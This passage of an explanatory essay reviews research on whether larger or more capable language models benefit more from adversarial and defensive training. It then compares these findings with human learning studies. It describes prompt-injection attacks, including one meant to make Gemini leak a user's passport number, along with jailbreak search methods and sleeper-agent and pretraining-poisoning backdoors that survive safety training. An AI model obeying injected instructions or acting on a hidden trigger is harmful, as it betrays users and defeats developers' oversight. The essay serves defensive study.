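Each attack targets the latest version of the model, so the examples adapt as the model improves. The researchers also lengthened the search for attacks from round to round.

They measured robustness by the attack success rate, which leaves out texts that the model misclassified even before the attack, so that a small model's ordinary mistakes aren't counted as a lack of robustness. This made little difference on spam, where the smallest Pythia model was already about 98% accurate and the largest about 99%. It mattered more on film reviews, where the figures were about 86% and 96%.

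Pythia suits this kind of experiment because its developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the larger models didn't see more text. Larger models are still generally more capable, though. In Qwen2.5 the amount of text also varies, and Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model saw 18 trillion tokens and the others 10.5 trillion.

### Size without defensive training

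Before adversarial training, larger models were often more robust, but not reliably. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed.

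Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack. But these models had already had safety training, and the researchers suspect that the larger ones had benefited more from it.

Later studies also found no dependable benefit from size alone. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reached this conclusion with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, larger Llama and Gemma models resisted attack better than smaller ones, but the pattern wasn't consistent across models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a model that scores the quality of answers. The middle size (3 billion parameters) was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better as model size increased.

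Image models show a clearer trend. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted the line

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39·log10(number of parameters)

so a model ten times as large would have a rate about 13 points lower. But the models differed in design and training data as well as size, and the tests included random distortions as well as deliberate attacks. The line therefore can't show what size alone does, or how much each model would gain from adversarial training.

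### Fewer examples but more computation

In Howe and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models were more sample-efficient, since they needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given attack success rate.

They also needed more computation. Training a model takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each example costs about 1,500 times as much to train on. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds, or 60,000 examples. To use less computation than that, the largest would have had to finish after about 40 examples. (Attackers spend computation too, and at every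 size studied, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their spending, though this advantage shrank as models grew.)

The design of the experiment may explain part of the larger models' advantage in learning from the same number of examples. To keep total computation similar across sizes, the researchers gave the largest model 5 rounds of training and the smallest 60. For both, the search for attacks grew steadily from 8 steps to 64 over the course of training. By the fifth round, the largest model was training on attacks from a 64-step search, and the smallest on attacks from a search of about 13 steps. The largest model had therefore seen much harder examples, though the same number of them. Repeating the experiment with attacks of equal strength for every model in each round would show how much this matters.

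### Similar improvement from different starting points

Howe and colleagues found that large and small models benefited proportionally from adversarial training. Large Pythia models that started with an advantage kept it but didn't increase it. The Qwen2.5 models differed less from each other throughout.

This may seem to contradict the finding that larger models need fewer examples, but a model that starts ahead will reach any given level sooner even if it improves no faster. Suppose a small model starts with an attack success rate of 90% and a large one with 50%, and each round lowers the log-odds of a successful attack by 1 for both:

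| Model | Attack success before | After three rounds | Fall in points | Share of successful attacks eliminated | Rounds needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 31% | 59 | 66% | 5.1 |
| Large | 50% | 5% | 45 | 91% | 2.9 |

The small model gains more in percentage points, while the large one gains more proportionally and reaches 5% sooner. In log-odds they gain equally, as the two employees in the email class did.

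*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a result closer to magnification, with adversarial training reducing attack success more in the large versions of two older language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, than in the smaller versions. The smaller versions also tended to be more vulnerable, so regression to the mean or a lack of room to improve can't easily explain why they gained less. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary texts, and even the large versions are very small by current standards.

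### Weak attacks and changed attacks

Developers rarely know what attacks their models will face, so Howe and colleagues also tested models on attacks that differed from those in training.

In one test, the researchers trained Pythia models on texts with random strings added, a weak form of attack, and then attacked them with strings chosen by a search. The training helped small models more than larger ones. Attack success against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. The researchers suspect that small models had been vulnerable to almost any unexpected text, so even random strings taught them something useful, while larger models had less to learn from such easy examples. If so, this is the kind of compensation we would expect from a class that covers what abler students already know.

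However, the smallest model had 250 rounds of this training and the largest had only 5, so some of the small models' larger gain may come from the extra training.

Larger models did better when the attack changed moderately. In training, the added string always came at the end of the text. When the researchers inserted it 90% of the way through instead, large Pythia models kept most of their protection against attacks on spam classification, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The difference in attack strength per round can't easily explain why some small models stopped improving, because by the end of training they had also faced attacks from a 64-step search.

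The result also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model's protection carried over on the spam task, but not on the harder task of judging which conversation was more harmless.

When the researchers moved the string to the beginning of the text, the protection did not transfer reliably at any model size. They ran this test only once per model because it was expensive, but bad luck is unlikely to explain the failure at every size.

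Some changes to the attack did not favour larger models. When the researchers switched to a different, weaker search method, models of all sizes kept protection in proportion to what they had gained against the original attack. They also held up when the search ran for twice as many steps as in training.

Whether larger models gain more therefore depends on what we measure:

| Measure | Do larger models gain more? |
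|---|---|
| Examples needed to reach a given level | Yes, they need fewer |
| Computation needed to reach a given level | No, they need more |
| Rate of improvement from the starting level | No, it is similar at all sizes |
| Protection against a strong attack after training on a weak one | No, small models gain more |
| Protection when the attack moves slightly | Yes, at least on some tasks |
| Protection when the attack moves to the start of the text | No, it is unreliable at all sizes |

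The number of examples would matter most to a developer who pays experts to write attacks by hand, so a large model would be a good choice. A developer who can generate attacks automatically may care more about computation. For a model that will face attackers in public, protection against changed attacks probably matters most, and increasing model size improved that protection only up to a point.

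### One defence on models from 4 to 109 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained models that sort texts into categories. Other researchers have trained chat models and agents to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. These studies usually measure how many attacks succeed out of all those tried, including attacks on tasks the model couldn't have done anyway.

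Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied one such defence to five models. They built about 19,000 training examples with an instruction hidden in the data, and trained each model to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to the hidden instruction. Two of their tests allow a comparison by size. One used the model's internal workings to search for text that would make it obey the hidden instruction. In the other, AgentDojo, the model used tools to carry out tasks such as reading a file.

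| Test and model | Attack success before | After | Fall in points | Share eliminated | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search attack, Llama 8B | 87.0% | 20.7% | 66 | 76% | 3.24 |
| Search attack, Llama 70B | 98.1% | 47.1% | 51 | 52% | 4.06 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen 4B | 3.4% | 0.7% | 3 | 79% | 1.61 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen 27B | 26.7% | 2.2% | 25 | 92% | 2.78 |

Against the search attack, the smaller model gained more in points and in proportion, while the larger one gained more in log-odds. The log-odds difference of 0.82 is unreliable, with a margin of error of about 1.2, because the test had only 208 cases and the undefended 70B model resisted about 4 of them. On AgentDojo, the larger model gained more on all three measures.

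The 4B model's low starting rate on AgentDojo is misleading, however. It completed only 43% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 90% for the 27B model, and a model that can't carry out the user's instructions may also fail to carry out the attacker's. The larger model had more to gain partly because it was able to do what attackers asked.

Chen and colleagues also compared three undefended Llama models, which helps separate capability from size because two of them had 70 billion parameters. Of those two, the model that was better at following instructions was easier to attack on every test they reported, so something other than size must have caused the difference. Better instruction-following is a plausible cause, but the developer may also have trained the two models differently in other ways.

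None of this is a clean test of the same training at different sizes. The models came from different families or generations, and the researchers used different training settings for different models. For example, the 70B model's learning rate was twice the 8B model's, while the 27B model's was half the 4B model's. They say a proper comparison would mean giving models of different sizes the same complete training after pretraining, which they didn't have the resources to do.

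### A stronger recipe on two models

A year later, much stronger attacks had made the difference between sizes look minor. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tested the 2025 defence against three attack methods that adapt to the model, two of which could make up to 800 attempts per case. They also developed a new defence that trains on harder attacks and uses a different training objective. The average results were:

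| Model | No defence | 2025 defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 99.6% | 89.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 27B | 99.4% | 92.6% | 9.2% |

The choice of defence affected attack success far more than the choice between these two models. Replacing the old defence with the new one lowered attack success by about 80 points in both models. With the new defence, the two models differed by only about 1 point.

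The larger model may have been at a disadvantage, though. Throughout the 8B model's training, the researchers searched for attacks against its current version, making up to 240 attempts per example. They reused these examples to train the 27B model because repeating the search would have cost too much. The larger model did as well as the smaller one despite training on attacks designed for the smaller one, and it might have done better with attacks designed for it. Against one of the three attack methods it was already well ahead, at 1.8% compared with 7.0%. But the models came from different companies, so we can't attribute the difference to size.

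Defences that change only the model's instructions are weaker evidence about training, but they don't help larger models more either. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that protective instructions helped smaller models more than larger ones. In *Robustness via Referencing* (2025), a method that has the model refer to the instruction it is carrying out worked about as well on a model with 7 billion parameters as on models with more than 70 billion.

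### Gemini 2.0 and 2.5

The companies that build the most capable models have published less evidence for comparing models by capability. The most useful report, Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), compared Gemini 2.0, which had no specific defence, with the more capable Gemini 2.5, which had adversarial training. The attacks were designed to make the model leak a user's passport number through an email or calendar tool. The training had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

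| Attack | Email, 2.0 to 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First method using ordinary language | 99.8% to 53.6% | 100% to 94.6% |
| Second method using ordinary language | 66.2% to 40.8% | 96.8% to 59.6% |
| Method using near-random text | 74.8% to 4.2% | 98.6% to 0% |

Attack success fell by an average of 47 percentage points, with similar drops for the calendar and email tools. But it fell by only about 29 points for attacks in ordinary language, compared with 85 for near-random text. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably contributed to the smaller improvement against ordinary-language attacks. A model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's instructions if it can understand them.

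That guess is reasonable, but the comparison can't test it because capability and adversarial training changed together. To separate them, Shi and colleagues would have needed a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training. If greater capability did make the model easier to attack, the training's effect was larger than the 47-point fall, and if it made the model harder to attack, the effect was smaller.

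The report gives some evidence about how capability relates to robustness without defensive training. The team had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and robustness to prompt injection hadn't improved nearly as much as general capability. Some versions that were better at following instructions were easier to attack.

It also shows that outdated attacks can exaggerate a gain. Attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Attacks designed for Gemini 2.5 worked far more often on it, including the one that succeeded 94.6% of the time. A fair comparison between two models therefore needs attacks designed for each.

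OpenAI's reports show that adversarial training works on capable models, but not whether more capable models gain more from it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that training GPT-5-Mini to follow trusted instructions over untrusted ones raised its average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, but it gives this result for only one model. In a later project, OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models, so that each side had to keep improving, and then used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more robust. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that robustness rose when the researchers increased the attacker's search, the amount of training and the variety of training situations. Because all three increased at once, the result doesn't show how much a more capable model would gain from a fixed amount of training.

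### Model size and training data in image recognition

Research on image models has done more to separate the effects of model size and training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained image classifiers with 6 to 316 million parameters. They varied the number of training images, from 5 to 100 million, and the images' quality. The classifiers had to sort small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, after an attacker had slightly altered the pixels.

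For images of a given quality, the researchers fitted the equation

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the model's loss, a measure of error that includes performance under attack. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. A larger model reduces the first term, and more images reduce the second. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinitely many training images.

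The equation implies that models of all sizes gain equally from extra adversarial training. Doubling the number of images lowers the loss by

(B/D^β)·(1 − 2^(−β))

and N doesn't appear in this expression. In the terms of the equation for aptitude-treatment interactions, b3 is zero. But Bartoldson and colleagues didn't discover this by testing for an interaction. They adapted the equation from research on ordinary language-model training, and its form leaves no room for one. It did predict the results of configurations they hadn't used to fit it, which suggests that any interaction within this range was fairly small, at least when measured by loss.

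The best way to use more computation depended on the quality of the training images. With the poorest images, the best use of ten times as much computation was to make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many images. With much better images, it was to make the model about 3.6 times as large and use about 2.7 times as many images. The models learned less from poor images, so it made sense to add fewer of them. Comparisons of model sizes may therefore lead to different conclusions when the training data is poor than when it is good.

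The equation also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, however large the model. The best model the researchers trained reached 74%. In a small test, people also got only about 90% right, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. These wrong labels cap scores on the test, so larger models will seem to gain less from further training as they approach the cap.

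### Implanted behaviour that survives safety training

Adversarial training can also fail to remove harmful behaviour that a model has already learned. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared and then to do something harmful. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training. The harmful behaviour often survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

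According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that describes the experiment, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their cue better. A model would then behave well in tests that lacked the exact cue but still misbehave when the cue appeared, which is worse than an obvious failure for a developer who doesn't know the cue.

In Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, the largest models benefited least from safety training. This doesn't contradict Howe and colleagues' results, because the two experiments set different tasks. Howe and colleagues trained models to handle inputs that outsiders had altered, and generated new attacks against each version of the model. Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove a habit triggered by a cue that the safety training wasn't supposed to contain.

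A follow-up found a similar pattern with size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, a small fraction of which taught a harmful response to a cue. They then gave the models ordinary further training to turn them into useful agents. In tests with one type of cue, they let each model respond 32 times to every request and counted the requests that produced the harmful response at least once:

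| Model size | Requests with at least one harmful response |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% |

With another type of cue the rates were much lower, but they still rose with size, from 2.1% to 10.5%.

All three models saw the same text, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether larger models learned the harmful response better or retained it better afterwards. Hu and colleagues couldn't measure the initial learning well before the further training, because the models hadn't yet learned the format of the test. In the largest model, the rate stayed between 91% and 93% through all three stages of further training. Those stages taught general skills and safe behaviour and didn't target the implanted response, so the study also doesn't show how well each size would respond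 to training designed to remove it.

Larger models needed fewer defensive examples and were more affected by harmful ones, possibly because they are more sample-efficient and so learn more from each example, whether it comes from the developer or an attacker. If so, whether a larger model ends up safer would depend on which examples it sees and in what order, and on whether the developer's examples cover the situations in which the harmful behaviour appears.

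## Whether findings about human learners apply to more capable models

The argument from human learners to AI models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Abler people gain more than others from the same training.
2. A more capable model corresponds to an abler person.
3. Defensive training corresponds to instruction.
4. Therefore, more capable models gain more than others from the same defensive training.

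The first premise is true of only some kinds of training, such as the method of loci. Even if it were true of all of them, the other two premises and the step to the conclusion would still have problems.

### Capability and human ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer general ability from this pattern. Language models show the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation on all of them. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

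Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a general factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests, compared with 40% to 60% in people. But models differ from a normal human sample because developers keep releasing better ones, so newer models tend to score higher than older ones on every test. Giving the same tests to a mixed group of children aged 6 to 16 would produce a similar result. Models also learn from much the same text, and developers try to raise their scores on well-known tests.

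Ilić and Gignac leave open whether capable models are intelligent or just knowledgeable, and even a strong general factor doesn't settle the question. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish correct answers that came from memorised knowledge from those that came from reasoning. The difference matters because, in people, prior knowledge has almost no average relationship with normalised gain, while general ability predicts how fast they learn at least some tasks.

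Making a model larger seems to increase its knowledge more than its other abilities. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), size explained 81% of the variation in models' factual knowledge but only about half of the variation in their command of language. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered 79.5% of questions correctly without reasoning first, compared with 53.9% for one with 1.5 billion. The benefit from reasoning grew mainly between about 1 and 8 billion parameters. So the difference between a large and a small model may be more like a difference in how much two people know than in how quickly they learn.

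Researchers can vary a model's prior learning while keeping its size fixed. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of a 1-billion-parameter model from different points in its initial training and taught each to follow instructions using the same data. The copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens started out better than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, but ended up as much as 3% worse on a test of following instructions. Longer initial training had made the model's parameters more sensitive to change, so further training destroyed more of what it had learned. The researchers didn't see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. People wouldn't expect a similar effect in human learners, with an extra year of school leaving employees worse at spotting fraud after a class on fraudulent emails.

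### Defensive training and instruction

The email class explains a rule and why it works. Adversarial training gives the model only examples with the correct responses, so it is more like practice with feedback than a lesson. The closest human evidence comes from tutoring software, where students differed much less in learning rate than in starting level. If the same is true of models, they would all gain roughly the same amount in log-odds. Howe and colleagues' findings are closer to this pattern than to magnification.

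Written instructions in a prompt are more like a lesson because they can explain things. But they don't change the model's parameters, so the developer has to supply them again in every new conversation. They work like a reference sheet that staff keep on their desks.

Defensive training may also wear off more in larger models. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that when researchers disturbed models after alignment training (training to behave as developers intend), the models tended to lose its effects and return to patterns from their initial training. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in those with more initial training. If defensive training fades in the same way, a larger model could gain more at first but lose more later.

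Even if the second and third premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow unless the cause of the human result also operated in models. Higher-ability people may gain more from the method of loci because they have more spare working memory. Nobody has shown that anything similar explains how larger models learn. If the causes differ, results from people and models could agree in one experiment but not in another.

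### The same examples, computation or final level

The best evidence that larger models learn faster comes from initial training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compared models with about a thousand to a billion parameters, and the larger ones reached the same performance with fewer examples and fewer training steps. Prior knowledge can't explain this, because the models started with none, just as the Army recruits had never seen the map symbols.

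Later research found a similar advantage in models that had already finished initial training. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 maths problems, rewarding correct answers. Their results fit the equation

log L = −k·log X + E

L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, X is the number of training examples or the amount of computation, and E is a constant for each model size. k measures how efficiently the model learns, and it rises with the number of parameters, N:

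k = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Kmax is the highest possible efficiency, and N0 is the model size at which efficiency reaches half of Kmax. Efficiency keeps rising with size, but more and more slowly, and the gains were small beyond 32 billion parameters.

A higher k means a model eliminates a larger share of its errors, but it may not gain more on other scales. Suppose k is 0.05 for a small model that gets 80% of problems wrong and 0.10 for a large one that gets 40% wrong. With ten times the training data, the small model's error rate falls to about 71% and the large model's to about 32%. The large model eliminates 21% of its errors and the small model 11%, but the small model gains slightly more in percentage points (8.7 versus 8.2) and more in log-odds (0.48 versus 0.36).

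Larger models also generally did better with equal computation, but the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because the same amount of computation allowed it more training steps. If the developer instead trains every model to the same final level, the models differ only in how much training they needed to reach it.

Giving every model the same problems also doesn't mean that they all have the same opportunity to learn. In Tan and colleagues' method, a model tries each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above its own average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G attempts give it something to learn from is

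1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The chance that eight attempts at a problem include both a success and a failure is 99% if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 8% if it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. Hard problems therefore favour strong models and easy problems favour weak ones, much as the level of a course affects which students gain more.

### The range of ability

Ability varies far more among models than among adults taking the same course. Most of those adults can read the instructions and follow an example, and those who can't rarely end up in the study. The models that Howe and colleagues compared differed in size more than a thousandfold, and very small models may be unable to do a task at all.

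Parameters aren't units of ability, so we can't say how many times wider the range of ability is among models than among people. But a relationship between ability and gain that looks straight among people may be a short piece of a curve. If training helps learners of middling ability most, as in the formula above and in Kühl and colleagues' account of learning from pictures, a correct finding about people could fail to hold for models, even if both were on the same curve.

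### Learning from a stronger model's solutions

Outside robustness, the clearest interactions between model and training method come from distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on answers written by a "teacher" model. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. In one comparison, the solutions were either short or long, with the long ones including more checking and reconsidering. These are the average scores on five maths tests:

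| Student model | After long solutions | After short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 13.7 |
| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
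| Llama 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 3.8 |

Short solutions worked better for every model with up to 3 billion parameters, and long ones worked better for every larger model, which is a crossover interaction. The choice of teacher had a similar but weaker effect. The smallest Qwen student did 3.5 points better with a 3-billion-parameter teacher than with a 72-billion-parameter one, while the largest did 6.5 points better with the larger teacher.

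Some of the differences for individual models are tiny. One of the five tests appears to have only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the five-test average by 0.67 points, more than the difference for Llama 3B. The consistent pattern across ten models is more convincing than any one model's result.

Knowledge of the subject may matter more than model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths was much less disadvantaged by long solutions than a general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suspect that small models struggle partly because they lack this knowledge.

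However, the table doesn't show how much any model gained, because it has no scores from before training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the comparisons with Qwen students, added those scores, and found that training had made the student worse in most cases. Li and colleagues had therefore mostly measured which solutions harmed the student less.

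Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which students had more to learn. When they compared a small teacher with a large one, training helped on 11 tasks, and on 8 of those the smallest students tended to do better with the small teacher. When they compared short solutions with long ones, training helped on 10 tasks, but the smallest students tended to do better with short solutions on only 2 of those. Most results came from single runs on about 100 questions per task, so each score has a margin of error of up to 10 points. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's at every size, largely because it supplied more correct solutions.

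*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) also found that stronger teachers don't reliably produce better students. It found no simple rule for matching students with teachers by size or model family.

### Worked examples and rules in prompts

The expertise reversal effect suggests that worked examples in a prompt should help weak models and hinder strong ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) supports the first prediction. On maths problems, examples clearly helped some weak or older models but generally didn't help recent strong ones. A recent model with 1.5 billion parameters did best without examples, while an older one with 7 billion benefited from them, so size didn't explain the difference.

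Some of the benefit of examples in earlier tests came from a scoring fault. The scoring program took the last number in each response as the answer, but models that saw no examples often put their answer in a box earlier in the response. The examples taught models to present answers in the form the program expected. After Cheng and colleagues fixed the fault, examples mostly made little difference to strong models, which seemed to ignore them. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm.

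Other studies don't fit a simple reversal. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five reasoning models high-quality solutions to similar problems. Accuracy fell in all five, including the smallest, and fell further with more examples. The models sometimes copied steps from a problem that looked similar but needed a different method. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found that some correct examples lowered accuracy and that smaller models were especially vulnerable, the opposite of expertise reversal.

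A set of rules came closer to producing a reversal. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared a simple request to think step by step with a prompt that also forbade common sense and outside knowledge. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 maths problems with the rules and 93 without them, while GPT-5 solved 94.0% of 1,317 problems with the rules and 96.4% without. The GPT-4o result is weak because the advantage came from four problems. If the prompts were equally good, all four would still favour the same prompt one time in eight. The GPT-5 result is firmer, and Khan attributes the lower score with the rules to the model taking problems too literally.

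Boredom is one explanation of the expertise reversal effect in people, but it has no established counterpart in models. Redundancy, or conflict with earlier training, might have one. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 problems that required a known scientific law, such as predicting when a cooling object will reach a certain temperature. They then added ten examples that followed the same law but showed only the measurements and the answers:

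| Subject | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% |

In every subject, the model relied less on the law and more on patterns in the examples. This did the most harm in economics, where the model had been applying the laws well. In geoscience, it had often recalled the right formula but applied it with the wrong conventions, and the examples helped correct this. With examples, three other models also did worse in economics and better in geoscience.

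The same model did well in one subject and badly in another, so differences in general ability can't explain the result. The result suggests that redundant information can do harm without boredom, though boredom may still explain why it harms people. Starting accuracy isn't a reliable guide to the effect of examples either, since they made no difference in physics and lowered accuracy in chemistry.

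### Guidance for AI agents

Developers also give models written guidance for longer tasks, such as editing documents or solving engineering problems. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 607 tasks with and without such guidance. Every model gained a little on average, and stronger models did not clearly gain more than weaker ones.

The researchers then picked out 103 tasks where guidance had helped stronger models clearly more than weak ones. On these tasks, guidance raised one strong model's score by 31.1 points and lowered the weakest model's by 8.8. Because the researchers chose the tasks for this difference, the contrast is little evidence about guidance in general. Some tasks would have qualified by chance even if guidance helped all models equally.

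The selected tasks are more useful for showing why weak models fail. These models broke a requirement stated in the guidance in 86% of their failed runs. When a strong model rewrote the guidance to be easier to follow, the three weakest models scored 5.1 to 14.1 points higher. This is the enhancer pattern, in which learners need some ability before an aid helps them.

Other aids help weaker models more. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems wrote programs to help two other models with reasoning tests. The weaker model's average score rose from 0.488 to 0.750 and the stronger one's from 0.761 to 0.871. The weaker model improved more in points, normalised gain (0.51 versus 0.46) and log-odds (1.15 versus 0.75). But the two models got different help. The weaker model's programs did more of the work in fixed code, which could replace reasoning that the model couldn't do. *Thinking to Recall*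 (2026) found that letting models reason before answering factual questions also helped less capable models more.

Whether more capable models gain more or less from support can depend on the type of task. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares ten models and reports that the more capable ones gained less from supporting software when they repaired specific faults in programs, but more when the work was open-ended.

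### Human evidence and direct experiments

Human research is most useful to AI developers as a source of hypotheses. For instance, the expertise reversal effect suggests testing whether defensive examples harm a model that already handles the attack well, and whether harder examples would work better. Researchers who compare only average results might never look for these effects.

Education research also reveals measurement mistakes that are just as easy to make with models. Education researchers learned long ago not to treat final scores as gains, a mistake Kajitsuka and colleagues found in earlier work on distillation. Test format can matter too. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that demanding formats, such as producing an answer instead of choosing one, generally lowered small models' scores more than large ones'. If training only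 taught a small model to cope with the format, its higher score could therefore be mistaken for a gain in the skill itself.

Ceiling effects are another shared problem, and *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) shows how to check for them. Greater size seemed to help models less in languages with plenty of training text, but a quarter of all scores were above 90%, so there was often little room to improve. The researchers repeated the analysis with the 20 of their 46 models that scored below 90% in English. The interaction between model size and amount of training text remained among these models, which ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

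The best argument against relying on human evidence is that researchers can test models directly. They can give identical copies of a model different training, which is impossible with a person, and test each copy on thousands of attacks. They can also vary size and initial training separately. For small and medium-sized models, this costs much less than recruiting the 2,000 employees that the company would need to detect a fairly large interaction. But testing each model on thousands of questions doesn't make up for having few models. Ten sizes from one family are only ten learners, and another family may behave differently.

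Experiments on the largest models are expensive, and often only the companies that build these models can run such experiments. When such experiments aren't possible, smaller models are probably a better guide than people. Tan and colleagues fitted an equation to models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted how the 72-billion-parameter model would learn.
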